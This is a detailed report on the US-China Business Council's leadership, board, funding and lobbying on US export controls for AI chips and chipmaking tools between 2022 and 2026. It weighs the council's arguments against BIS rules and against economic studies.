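# The US-China Business Council's leaders and their lobbying on AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

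## The council, its leaders and the rules they contest

The US-China Business Council (USCBC) is a Washington trade association of about 270 American companies that do business in China. It gives its members research and advice, runs conferences, and argues their case to both governments, including on export controls. These rules forbid companies to sell or send listed items abroad without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on civilian technology with military uses. In October 2022, BIS ended nearly all sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of many of the machines that make advanced chips. Two council presidents, Craig Allen and then Sean Stein, have since argued against such broad controls while accepting narrow ones aimed at military uses.

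### Origins and money

The White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department backed the council's creation in 1973, the year after President Nixon's visit to China. Frederick Dent, then commerce secretary, picked its first executive committee from prominent business leaders. It began as the National Council for US-China Trade and opened a Beijing office in 1979. By 1982 it had about 400 members. Membership had fallen to roughly 200 when the US-China Business Council (2018) announced Allen's appointment. It was back above 260 by early 2022, according to the council's *USCBC Welcomes Rory Murphy as New Head of Government Affairs* (2022). This growth came during the tariff war that began in 2018.

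Under US tax law the council is a 501(c)(6) organization, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. It pays no income tax on its dues and may lobby for its members' business interests without the limits that apply to charities. According to a brochure from the US-China Business Council (2026), annual dues range from $3,600 for a company with sales under $50 million to $36,000 for one with sales of $50 billion or more. Law, accounting and consulting firms pay between $3,600 and $18,000, depending on headcount, and investment firms pay $18,000 or $24,000. Members are normally companies incorporated in the United States, though the council considers foreign companies with a US-incorporated office case by case. It does not admit other trade associations, media organizations or government-affiliated bodies.

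The council took in $7.6 million in 2024, according to 990finder's *US China Business Council*, which reproduces figures from nonprofits' tax returns. About $6.1 million of that was program service revenue, meaning what members and customers paid for its services. The council spent $7.9 million, including $5.4 million on salaries and benefits for about 40 staff. At the top rate of dues, even the largest chipmaker contributes less than half of one percent of the council's revenue.

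### The two presidents

Allen came from the Commerce Department, which writes the controls, but he worked on the side that promotes exports. He joined its International Trade Administration as an intern in 1985, worked as an economist in its China office, and moved to Taipei in 1988 to run the American trade center, according to *Craig Allen*, a biography from Drexel University's LeBow business school. He was later posted to China three times, the last as senior commercial officer from 2002. He then became deputy assistant secretary for Asia, and later for China, before serving as ambassador to Brunei. He became the council's sixth president on July 26, 2018, succeeding John Frisbie, who had held the job since 2004.

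Allen spoke at a 2023 symposium held by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, about the costs of US-China tension, which he expected to rise for chip suppliers, manufacturers and buyers. He announced early in 2024 that he would retire, and he left on December 31. The council paid him about $572,000 that year. In February 2025 he joined the Cohen Group, the consulting firm of former defense secretary William Cohen, who had sat on the council's board.

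Stein had been a diplomat for nearly three decades. The council's biography *Sean Stein* lists posts as consul general in Shenyang and Shanghai, an earlier post at the consulate in Chengdu, and work on the State Department's China desk. After leaving government, he co-chaired the China policy practice at the law firm Covington & Burling, where he helped companies deal with conflicting US and Chinese policies. He also chaired the American Chamber of Commerce in China (AmCham China). The council named him its seventh president on September 10, 2024, in *USCBC Names Longtime US-China Policy and Business Leader Sean Stein* (2024). He started on November 4, so the two men overlapped for eight weeks.

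Both presidents knew Chinese ministries and American agencies from long service, but neither had made a career in semiconductors. Stein had more recently advised companies facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

### The board and the chip industry

The board consists of chief executives and other senior corporate figures. Marc Casper of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a maker of laboratory instruments, chaired it for two years until June 2024, when the US-China Business Council (2024) announced the election of Raj Subramaniam of FedEx. Subramaniam also served two years, and Ryan McInerney of Visa succeeded him on June 17, 2026 (*USCBC Elects Visa CEO Ryan McInerney as Board Chair*, 2026).

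Below the chair, the chip industry has had a small presence on the board throughout. Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the phone-chip company Qualcomm, was re-elected as a vice chair in June 2024. Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron, which makes memory chips, joined the board at the same election. The US-China Business Council (2025) renewed Amon's post a year later and added eight directors, none from a chipmaker. Ten more joined in June 2026, including Hassane El-Khoury of onsemi, which makes power chips and sensors, and Sassine Ghazi of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. The 2026 announcement lists Geoff Martha of Medtronic and Bill Brown of 3M as the vice chairs. Amon is no longer listed as one, though he was still traveling with the board that September.

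By a rough count from the council's 2024 tax return, 52 people served as directors at some point that year, and two of them, Amon and Mehrotra, ran chip companies. The board had 38 voting members. The other directors came from firms such as Walmart, Pfizer, Boeing, PepsiCo, Goldman Sachs and Starbucks. A few of the other directors' firms have an indirect stake in chips. Apple designs its own, and Air Products supplies gases to chip factories.

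No executive from Nvidia, AMD or Intel served on the board in 2024, nor did any from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, the big American makers of chipmaking tools. None of the new directors in 2025 or 2026 came from these six companies, which have the most to lose from the controls. They may still be members of the council, since a member need not hold a board seat, but they do not help to run it.

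Chip companies also lobby on their own. Fortune's *Semiconductor CEOs head to Washington to fight China chip sales restrictions* (2023) describes their chief executives doing so that July, when China provided about a quarter of Intel's sales and a fifth of Nvidia's. The council adds breadth because it also speaks for banks, drugmakers and airlines' suppliers when it argues that chip controls harm American business. Most of these companies sell nothing that the chip rules cover, but they have reason to fear Chinese retaliation or a general worsening of trade relations.

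### How the council lobbies

The council does most of its work on export controls in writing. BIS often issues its chip controls as interim final rules, which it publishes before considering public comments, often with immediate effect, and may later revise. *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) answered two rules of October 2023 (its printed date, January 17, 2023, must be an error for 2024). *USCBC comment on December 5 and January 16 export control rules* addressed a later pair and opened by arguing that members' market share in China pays for advanced work and jobs at home. Because companies are already subject to an interim final rule when comments arrive, the council is usually asking BIS to narrow a rule and seldom has the chance to stop one.

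The council uses survey figures in these filings and in meetings with officials. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), for example, reports members' losses from slow licensing. The Washington office deals with Congress, the White House, the Commerce, State and Treasury departments and the US Trade Representative. Beijing staff deal with the Chinese ministries, and the Shanghai office deals with provincial governments.

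Federal disclosure records show some of the Washington work. The council has had a lobbying registration for its own staff since July 2019, and in March 2022 it also hired Akin Gump, a large law and lobbying firm. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2022) names five lobbyists. Clete Willems had been a deputy assistant to President Trump and, before that, a lawyer at the US Trade Representative's office. Josh Teitelbaum had been a deputy assistant secretary of commerce, and Casey Higgins had been trade counsel to House Speaker Paul Ryan. The bills on the form are:

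- the America COMPETES Act (H.R. 4521) and its Senate counterpart, the US Innovation and Competition Act (S. 1260), two versions of a large package on competition with China
- the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act (S. 1854), a proposal for government review of American investment abroad

The form also lists tariff exclusions and outbound investment reviews, and ends with "general issues related to export controls and market access." ProPublica's *Lobbying by The US-China Business Council*, which draws on later filings, shows contacts with the House of Representatives and the White House Office.

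This engagement began seven months before the October 2022 rules, and investment screening and tariffs take up more of the registration form than chips do. That may be because BIS can decide which chips need a license without a new law from Congress. The registration lists no dollar figure because lobbying firms report their fees in later quarterly filings. The council's 2024 tax return shows that it spent $2.4 million on everything other than salaries, benefits and grants. That total included rent, travel and events, so any fees for outside lobbyists that year were below $2.4 million.

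The board also goes to Beijing every year. In July 2025 Subramaniam led a two-day visit that included meetings with Wang Yi, the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao. *USCBC Board Visits China Amid Trade Talks to Promote Bilateral Commercial Ties* (2025) names executives from Apple, Boeing, Goldman Sachs and others, but nobody from a chip company. The September 2026 delegation met Premier Li Qiang and included the chip executives Amon and El-Khoury, according to *USCBC Annual Board Delegation Visit to China* (2026). Neither release mentions export controls. Stein's public remarks were about tariffs and market access in 2025 and about a more stable commercial relationship in 2026.

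Access of this kind draws political criticism in Washington. In November 2023 the council and the National Committee on US-China Relations hosted a dinner for President Xi Jinping in San Francisco. Two days before the event, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), which Congress set up to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Allen objecting that the hosts were selling $40,000 tickets for seats at Xi's table. The committee called it "unconscionable" that American companies might pay to join a dinner with officials it held responsible for genocide.

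### How an export control works

BIS describes controlled items on the Commerce Control List, often by their technical performance, and sets out which destinations require a license. Before shipping, a seller has to check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. If any of the answers triggers a license requirement, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments, such as Defense and State, and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. The seller cannot ship while it waits, so a slow answer can also lose a customer.

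Whether an exporter gets a license depends largely on the standard that officials apply. An application has a real chance under case-by-case review, but under a "presumption of denial" BIS starts by assuming it will refuse, so the license requirement works as a ban.

BIS also uses the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations to which sellers may not send specified US items without a license. This lets BIS restrict a particular buyer without restricting the whole country. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Because practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, the rule lets BIS control chips that never pass through the United States.

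### Why AI chips and chipmaking tools

The October 7, 2022 rules required a license to export a chip to China only if it met both of two thresholds. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives these as 300 trillion operations per second or more and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed mattered because AI developers train large models on thousands of chips wired together, whereas a games console needs only one fast chip. For chips that met both thresholds, the presumption of denial applied to every buyer in China, including an American company running a data center there.

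The controls apply to every buyer, although the stated worry was the Chinese military. To explain this, CSIS pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which aims to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces, and to the record of narrower controls. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales stopped, but shell companies kept buying the banned chips, and the university's later supercomputers still ran on them. The case is relevant to the council's position because the council says it can accept controls aimed only at military users. It is a single case, and better enforcement might have changed the outcome, but anyone who argues for narrow controls has to explain how they would stop the shell companies.

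The controls on tools, unlike those on chips, were meant to keep China from making advanced chips itself. The Commerce Department had informed Nvidia and AMD of the chip restrictions by letter, and the restrictions became public on September 1, 2022, five weeks before the rest of the policy. Critics quickly argued that if Nvidia and AMD could not sell to China, Chinese chip designers would get the revenue, and with it the scale they needed to catch up. This argument is now known as backfill. CSIS accepted the reasoning but thought it applied only to a policy that restricted chips alone, because a Chinese designer with plenty of customers still needs someone to make its chips. The October rules barred factories abroad from making high-end AI chips for Chinese firms, and cut off the American machines that a factory in China would need to make them instead. They covered equipment for logic chips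 at roughly the 16-nanometer generation and below, for DRAM memory at 18 nanometers and below, and for NAND memory with 128 or more layers. A further restriction, on American components, was meant to keep China from building the machines itself.

The answer to backfill therefore depends on the tool controls, and in October 2022 nobody knew how well they would work. The rules also cut off the visiting American engineers and spare parts that Chinese factories relied on. But Chinese buyers had expected the restrictions and had been stockpiling much more equipment than they expected to need.

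## Craig Allen and the chip controls of 2022 to 2024

The council responded to each of the Biden administration's main chip rules, and its objections grew as the rules expanded. In January 2023 it mostly wanted BIS to clarify the first rules. By the time Allen retired at the end of 2024, he was arguing that the controls had strengthened the Chinese companies they were meant to hold back.

### The October 2022 rules

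Allen seems to have made no public statement about the October 7 rules in the month they appeared. A week after their release, the council's podcast, *China Business Minute*, announced his first trip to China in three years. He discussed the rules the following January in an interview with Chris Marquis, *Key issues in U.S.-China business relations in 2023*, saying that BIS had put them into effect "without any warning whatsoever" and that this had disrupted the industry. He slightly overstated the lack of warning, since the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD had become public five weeks before the rules and Chinese factories had already been stockpiling tools. But BIS had published no draft of the wider rules, so companies had to work out what they meant after they were already in force.

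Allen linked the rules to a September 16, 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In Allen's summary, the United States had once been content to stay one or two generations of technology ahead and now wanted to be as far ahead as possible.

The council filed its written response, *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on January 13. It supported licensing that focused on "identifiable military end users and uses." Most of the filing, though, was about terms BIS had not defined, including "facility," "support" and "servicing."

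The rules restricted what Americans could do to support advanced chip production in China, and "support" included shipping. A freight company may know the weight and destination of a crate without knowing what chips the machine inside can make. The council also asked whether the restrictions reached someone who only processed a payment, and whether a "facility" included a design office or a site that only tested chips. It said the uncertainty was holding back exports of borderline products, but gave no figures. It proposed to define "facilitation" as "authorizing, servicing, and conducting support on the production of advanced nodes," but this would not have helped much because it relies on three of the other words the council had called unclear.

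The council also asked for a public list of the factories the rules covered. BIS had published technical criteria and left each supplier to find out which Chinese factories met them. A list would save dozens of suppliers from investigating the same site. But a factory can change what it makes faster than BIS can update a list, and a Chinese company could move advanced production to a building BIS had not named. The council partly conceded this, since it expected the rules to cover more factories as China's industry advanced.

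Factories that make both old and new kinds of chip posed a harder problem. BIS had explained that it applied the rule building by building. Suppose a company makes 28-nanometer chips for cars on most of its machines and 14-nanometer chips on the rest. An American supplier would need a license even to replace a machine on the 28-nanometer line if both lines were in the same building, but would not need that license if the 14-nanometer line were next door. The council asked BIS to work with industry on a way to let the older production continue while blocking the advanced production.

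The result does look arbitrary. But the council argued that these factories can make a wide variety of chips, which is also a reason to treat the whole building as a single facility. Because some machines can serve either production line, BIS would have to trust the owner after delivery or inspect the factory floor, and the council proposed no way of checking.

The filing's broadest warning was that Chinese customers would build supply chains with American firms "designed out." A chipmaker that builds a production line around a Japanese machine will probably buy Japanese parts and service for years, so the American supplier loses more than one sale. The council asked BIS to develop shared controls with allies as soon as possible. The chip industry's trade group had made the same point in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies,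 Industry Says* (2022). The government did not really disagree. A senior US official acknowledged that Washington had acted alone but expected a deal with other countries soon, as Ben Jiang reported in *China's state-backed trade body hits out at Biden's chip controls*.

### The October 2023 rules

BIS revised its controls on October 17, 2023. Nvidia had designed versions of its AI chips for China with connections just slow enough to fall below the 2022 limit. The new rules dropped the limit on connection speed and instead restricted chips based on their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area. They also extended the chip restrictions to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company took delivery elsewhere. A companion rule widened the controls on chipmaking tools.

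The headquarters test covered Chinese companies that buy through subsidiaries abroad. If a data center company in Malaysia orders chips, the seller has to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is based, and private companies often do not disclose their owners. In a January 2024 comment, the US-China Business Council called the test vague enough to catch firms with only minority Chinese ownership. It predicted that companies would spend heavily on checks "unlikely to catch restricted entities." It asked for measurable criteria, examples and a continually updated list of the companies covered.

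Clearer criteria would help honest sellers and have little downside for the government. A list alone is less reliable because it would not include new shell companies, and shell companies had got around the 2015 ban on Intel's Xeon processors.

The council also objected to Notified Advanced Computing, a process meant to make some less powerful chips easier to sell. The seller tells BIS about a planned sale and waits for approval. The council called this "a slimmed-down license" and asked BIS to review each product once, after which companies could report their sales annually. It also proposed bulk approvals and reports after shipment, and wanted BIS to let distributors take part, since they handle many of the consumer products concerned.

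Waiting for approval is a burden for a company selling thousands of ordinary graphics cards, but it gives BIS a chance to stop a suspicious order. A report after shipment comes too late to do that, though it may help investigators find the buyer.

Another proposal, on repairs, took better account of the government's worry. Chinese consumer law requires manufacturers to supply replacement parts for up to two years, and the council said that some products, such as video game consoles, contained parts that now fell under the controls. It suggested an exception for products sold before November 17, 2023. BIS could require customers to return the broken part for the manufacturer to destroy, so the number of controlled chips in China would stay the same.

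The council went further by requesting a "sliding scale," under which BIS would move its tool thresholds as technology improved. BIS had set them at particular generations of chip. The council argued that fixed thresholds would eventually cover equipment that nobody considered advanced, and that American losses would keep growing. Under a sliding scale, to take a hypothetical example, BIS might at first block tools for 16-nanometer chips and, some years later, block only tools for 7-nanometer chips.

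A fixed threshold, if it works, widens the gap by holding China in place while the leading companies advance, whereas a sliding one keeps the gap roughly constant, which is close to the older policy that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. The council presented its proposal as a missing mechanism, but accepting it would have changed the purpose of the controls. Its case was stronger for products that Chinese buyers could already replace with domestic ones, because banning those exports reduces American sales and denies China little. It asked BIS to track such replacements and to reconsider its licensing where "fully domestic alternatives exist."

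BIS had also asked for views on controlling infrastructure as a service, the computing power that customers rent from cloud companies. Remote access of this kind lets a Chinese company use chips that it cannot buy. The council had four requests:

- a long period of notice and comment, with BIS considering the comments before any control took effect
- a formal study of the economic and strategic effects, including whether customers would leave American cloud companies
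- coordination with allies beforehand
- controls on only a narrow, clearly defined set of entities that posed identifiable security risks

The first request addressed the council's old complaint about rules that take effect before anyone can comment. The last request again left open how a cloud company would recognize a front company renting chips for someone else. In 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

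### Did allies' firms take the sales?

The backfill argument appeared in both comments. Allen put it more bluntly on May 21, 2024, at a Georgetown University trade conference. "The Europeans and the Japanese rejoice at the opportunity to sell their products," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Continuing to 'Backfill' Items Under US Trade Controls on China*. He said the Europeans told Washington and Beijing what each wanted to hear and then sold as much as they could.

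Brian Janovitz, a lawyer at the US Trade Representative's office who was on the same panel, said he was "disheartened" by this. He thought the administration was making progress, though slowly, because allies have different laws and bureaucracies. But his example was a European investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars, which has little to do with the sale of chipmaking tools.

In its 2024 comment, the council cited Chinese customs data as evidence that export controls had "not meaningfully reduced" China's imports of chipmaking tools from US allies. It gave no amounts or dates and did not distinguish between types of tools, so the claim is hard to assess.

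One difficulty is timing, because Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect on July 23, 2023, and the Dutch ones on September 1. In January 2024 the council had at most about five months of data from after both countries had acted. For most of the time since October 2022, Japanese and Dutch companies had been free to sell much of what American companies could not. Steady imports in that period support the council's warning about acting alone, but they are very little evidence of how well the controls work when allies join in.

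Stockpiling makes the figures even harder to interpret. Buyers order early when they expect a ban, so imports may rise before a control takes effect and fall afterward. Chinese factories also buy a lot of equipment for making older chips, and those purchases can continue even if the controls on advanced tools work perfectly.

A better test would measure whether factories that could no longer buy particular machines from American companies bought more of them from allied suppliers, and would track those purchases for a year or two after the Dutch and Japanese controls began. The council came closest to this in its comment when it said that members had reported losing sales to foreign competitors. These reports are direct evidence of backfill, but they come from companies with a stake in the controls, and the council did not say how large the losses were.

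Other analysts shared some of the concern. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* noted gaps in compliance between American companies and those of allies, and warned that lost market share could deprive American firms of money for the next generation of technology. But American losses do not always benefit China. If a Japanese machine does the same job, the American company loses a sale and the Chinese factory loses almost nothing, but if the only replacement is a worse Chinese machine, the control hurts both of them. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concluded that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead, which could be true even if other suppliers replaced many of the lost American sales.

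The council's idea of "alignment" with allies also shifted. In January 2023 it wanted other countries to adopt controls like the American ones. A year later it asked BIS to bring US rules closer to those of Japan and the Netherlands, which it described as less strict. Neither country had equivalent restrictions on what its citizens could do in China, or on unnamed parts designed for controlled machines. The council still wanted more coordination with countries that had no similar controls, so it had not given up on tighter controls elsewhere.

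Either kind of alignment would have put American companies on a more equal footing, but the two would have had opposite effects on Chinese factories. Matching the Dutch and Japanese rules would have let American engineers and spare parts back into factories that had depended on them. That is a large concession for anyone who thinks the controls are worth having, and the customs claim, which has no date or figures, is not enough to justify it.

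### The dinner for Xi Jinping

Some critics cared less about the council's reasoning than about its ties to Beijing, which had drawn the most attention when it co-hosted a dinner for Xi in November 2023. The House Select Committee on the CCP gave Allen until November 21 to provide a full list of ticket buyers and a separate list of those who had paid $40,000. It also asked how the hosts would divide any profits and what they had done to defend human rights in China.

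Asia Times reported that an ordinary seat at the event cost $2,000, while $40,000 bought eight seats at one table plus one at Xi's. Such prices were routine for visits by Chinese presidents, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Both hosts declined to comment to Reuters before the event.

The two groups publicly defended the dinner afterward in the *USCBC-NCUSCR Joint Statement Following Event to Welcome President Xi Jinping* (2023). They called it part of a "longstanding tradition" of events for visiting Chinese leaders and said that communication made relations more stable. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had given a welcome on behalf of the administration, less than a month after her department tightened the chip rules. Her presence makes it harder to call attendance disloyal. The statement left out the guest list and the money, and the council does not appear to have published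 an answer to the committee. That January, when the committee was being set up, Allen had told Marquis that the council would "fully support" its work.

An older criticism came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2021), a Washington think tank that favors a harder line on China. In *All Over the Map*, Nathan Picarsic and Emily de la Bruyère argued that Beijing uses its relationships with American state and local leaders for "malign influence," and they identified the council as a key facilitator. The council seems to have made no detailed public reply. The report appeared almost a year before the first chip rules and dealt with state and local politics, so it has little bearing on whether the council was right about semiconductors.

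The council also used its access to complain to Beijing. After a meeting with Xi in March 2024, it said in *USCBC Leaders Invited to Discuss Commercial Relations with President Xi* (2024) that its leaders had raised the decline in trade and investment and urged China to address longstanding concerns. Allen also publicly called for Beijing to cancel Document 79, a reportedly secret order that tells state-owned companies to remove foreign information technology. These complaints also served the interests of the council's members, but they count against the idea that it simply repeated Beijing's position.

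### Allen's last months

Later in 2024 the council had a rare chance to comment on controls before they took effect. BIS had proposed rules covering four classes of foreign customer, including military and intelligence bodies. Sellers would often have to decide for themselves whether a customer fell into one of these classes. In *USCBC Concerned Proposed US Export Control Rules Are Too Broad* (2024), published on October 11, Allen said the proposals would restrict trade "in areas with little national security risk" and gave public health as an example of a field that might suffer.

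The announcement cited the "small yard, high fence," the Biden administration's phrase for guarding a few technologies tightly. The council wanted BIS to apply the new rules only to companies on the Entity List and products on the Commerce Control List. This would have moved the work of identifying dangerous customers from companies to the government. It would also have exempted any military customer that BIS had not yet identified, although the council had said for years that it accepted controls on military users.

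On December 2 the administration instead restricted 24 more types of chipmaking tool, three software tools and advanced memory chips, and added about 140 companies to the Entity List. It also expanded the foreign direct product rule, so that a foreign-made tool could fall under US control if it contained even one chip made with American technology. This partly addressed backfill, since it reached suppliers outside the United States. However, Deng (2024) reported in *Appeal for levelheaded cooperation expressed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, that some US-aligned countries might receive exemptions. The council formally commented on these rules in 2025, under Stein.

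Allen responded eight days later in a keynote speech at a CSIS and Stanford conference. China had answered at once by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and graphite to the United States, and four Chinese trade associations had warned their members about buying American products. Allen called the reaction "much more robust than I had expected." He also worried that Congress, which was considering its own controls on remote access, was "only going to push in one direction."

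Allen mainly argued that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to replace imports, which years of Chinese government campaigns had failed to do. The companies had paid little attention to those campaigns, he said, but the controls made them fear losing their suppliers, and they began to "delete A," meaning to design American companies out of their products. He also said that Beijing had learned from the controls exactly which technologies to subsidize, and that when Washington restricted the work of Americans at Chinese chip factories, many engineers chose to stay in China with their families and joined competitors of the US firms.

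According to Allen, the licensing process itself drove some customers away. To get a license, an American company must tell BIS who its customers' customers are and what they are able to make. China may treat this information as a state secret, so collecting it could endanger the company's employees there. Many Chinese buyers preferred to find another supplier. American companies could therefore lose sales even when BIS would have approved them.

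Allen cited Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, as a company that had benefited from the controls, and said its revenue had quadrupled in two years. That looks too high, as Naura's reported revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. Doubling still fits his argument that Chinese factories had turned to domestic suppliers, but it does not show how much of the growth came from the controls. Allen noted in the same speech that Beijing had been moving money from real estate into technology, and in his 2023 talk for SEMI he had dated its heavy chip subsidies to the early 2010s, before the controls.

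Allen also recalled telling a former Chinese industry minister that the Made in China 2025 program broke world trade rules. The minister blamed US export controls. But China launched the program in 2015, seven years before the October 2022 controls, so those controls can at most have sped it up. Allen's claim that they did is plausible, and the change he described in buyers' attitudes is good evidence for it. But he could not show whether faster Chinese investment made up for the machines, parts and expertise that the controls took away.

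The Star led its report on the speech with Allen's warning that private Chinese companies were becoming "wickedly competitive." Deng reported that Allen also asked the two governments to discuss their security concerns and settle "what is go and what is no go." Allen said he had great confidence that the incoming Trump administration would recognize the economic importance of the relationship with China.

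## Sean Stein and the case for rethinking controls in 2025

Stein inherited two sets of rules that the Biden administration had issued shortly before leaving office, in December 2024 and on January 16, 2025. The January rules set new checks for factories that make or package chips for other companies and widened the definition of advanced memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) moved the deadline for comments on the December rules to March 14. The council posted its comment in March, so it probably filed on or shortly before the 14th.

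Under Allen, the council had mostly asked BIS to clarify or adjust its rules. The council's *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025) asked BIS to "holistically reexamine its system" instead of answering each Chinese advance with tighter controls. In January 2023 the council had asked what "servicing" meant, but now it wanted BIS to "nullify" the limits on Americans servicing machines in China and to consider new ones only alongside allies.

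The US-China Business Council had already gone further in a paper for the new administration, *American Business Community's Priorities for Fair US-China Commercial Relations*, published in February 2025. The council proposed that export controls apply only to items that allies also control, and not to products that China can already make. The second condition is easy to defend, but the first would let allies end an American control by declining to copy it, even where none of their companies sold a substitute.

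### What the council asked BIS to change

In the March comment, the council again asked for a sliding scale for tool controls and proposed a way to apply it. BIS would formally assess foreign availability, meaning whether a supplier outside the United States already sells a comparable product. Companies could apply for an assessment. BIS would compare the technologies directly and would count products from Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands until those countries' controls matched American ones.

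The council also objected that, under the December rules, a single chip could bring a foreign-made machine under US control. It said toolmakers could not trace every chip and would avoid American parts altogether. It proposed controlling only machines in which more than 10 percent of the chips were of US origin.

This would not remove the tracing problem, because a toolmaker would still need to know where its chips came from to show that it was below 10 percent. The proposal also conflicted with the council's complaint about backfill. The December rules had put similar limits on some of the foreign competitors the council had complained about, and the council now wanted to exempt many of them.

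Its objection on memory chips was more technical and rather stronger. In October 2022, BIS had drawn the line for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at a "half-pitch" of 18 nanometers, a measure of how tightly a chip's features are packed. It later switched to the area of a memory cell, which in the usual design is six times the square of the half-pitch:

- 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometers, or about 0.0019 square micrometers, the limit in the December 2024 rules
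- 6 × 20.8² = 2,596 square nanometers, or about 0.0026 square micrometers, the limit in the January 2025 rules

The January change brought older memory under the rules, which cover cells smaller than the limit. The council said that every major manufacturer had been making 20.8-nanometer memory for years, while the most advanced products were at 14 nanometers. BIS had said it wanted to prevent workarounds, especially in making high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. Manufacturers connect the layers of a stack with vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The council suggested dropping the limits on cell area and density and keeping only a third test, which covers memory with more than 3,000 of these wires per chip.

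That test would separate stacked memory from ordinary memory quite well. But it describes the finished chip, and BIS was also trying to control the machines used to make chips. A company might buy machines for ordinary memory and later use many of them to make stacked memory. As an alternative, the council proposed a license exception for buyers with good compliance records, once BIS had confirmation that they would not make high-bandwidth memory, but it did not say who would check this.

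### Have the controls helped Chinese suppliers?

The council argued for reexamining the whole system on the grounds that controls helped Chinese toolmakers and hurt American ones. When a control removes an American supplier from the Chinese market, a factory that would have preferred the American machine buys a Chinese one. The Chinese toolmaker earns money and learns from seeing its machine in use, so its next machine is better. Meanwhile, the American company has less to spend on research and becomes weaker in every market.

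The council conceded that the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, which dated to the 1960s. But it argued that they made the ambition easier to achieve, because Chinese toolmakers no longer had to compete with American ones for Chinese customers.

Its main example was Naura, the toolmaker Allen had cited in December. The council reported that Naura's revenue rose 46 percent in the first half of 2024 and that the company had become the world's sixth-largest toolmaker by early 2025. It also wrongly called Naura's revenue before 2022 "stagnant." Naura's annual results show that revenue grew by about half in 2020 and about 60 percent in 2021. This growth began before the October 2022 controls, though the controls may have helped sustain it.

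The national figures have a similar problem. According to the council, Chinese companies' share of the country's market for chipmaking tools rose from 7.2 percent in 2020 to 13.6 percent. Some of that increase may have come before the controls, and foreign suppliers still had more than 86 percent of the market. The sales that American companies lost to Dutch or Japanese competitors also didn't benefit Naura.

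The council attributed a $130 billion loss in American companies' market value to "US export controls on semiconductors." The figure comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a working paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economists instead measured how American suppliers' shares moved when BIS added their Chinese customers to the Entity List and two similar lists, after allowing for movements in the wider market.

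The share-price sample covered 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. Their shares fell by an extra 2.5 percent on average, or $857 million per company, which multiplied by 156 is roughly the published total. The listed customers worked in telecommunications and transportation as well as electronics. The study therefore measured how much market value suppliers lost when named customers were added to lists, and did not isolate the effect of the October 2022 chip rules.

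This is awkward for the council, which has long preferred lists of named companies to broad controls. The study suggests that lists can be expensive too, partly because suppliers become cautious. After a customer was listed, suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers, including unlisted ones, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships. They did not make up for this with new customers at home or in allied countries over the next three years.

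Other findings support parts of the council's argument. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and the revenue of their suppliers outside the United States rose, while the American suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment fell. But the American suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues took as a sign that their long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. Capital spending is not the same as research spending, so the council could still be right that members had cut research, though the study does not show it.

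Some evidence suggests that controls can also spur Chinese research. *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes a second study, which linked controls between 2007 and 2019 to more "high-quality innovations" by Chinese companies. Those controls came before the much broader rules of October 2022.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, thinks the tool controls have worked. After leaving government, he joined Covington, a law firm where Stein had also worked. In remarks the firm published, he said that Chinese chips were "a couple of generations behind" and that the tool controls limited China's ability to produce advanced ones at all, let alone in quantity. He also dismissed concerns about lost revenue, saying American companies could sell to data centers elsewhere. Estevez was defending rules he had helped write, but others have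 made the same case in more detail.

At a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, Chris McGuire compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. He said Huawei's 2026 chip would be worse than its 2025 one, and that Huawei would not really have a chip that matched Nvidia's H200, already a generation old, until 2028. Company plans can change, and they are a better guide to a chip's quality than to how many a factory can make. Still, a planned decline from one year to the next is hard to reconcile with the idea that controls have already made China self-sufficient in AI chips.

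Rush Doshi, another speaker, pointed out that Nvidia's chips for China would come from the same Taiwanese factories as its chips for American customers. When AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the chips it would have sold to China to someone else. The New York Fed study, in which suppliers failed to replace lost customers, seems to contradict this, but it covered many products and mostly earlier years. The council's argument about lost revenue is therefore weakest for the best AI chips. It is more convincing for tools and components, where a Chinese factory may be the only buyer for a particular order.

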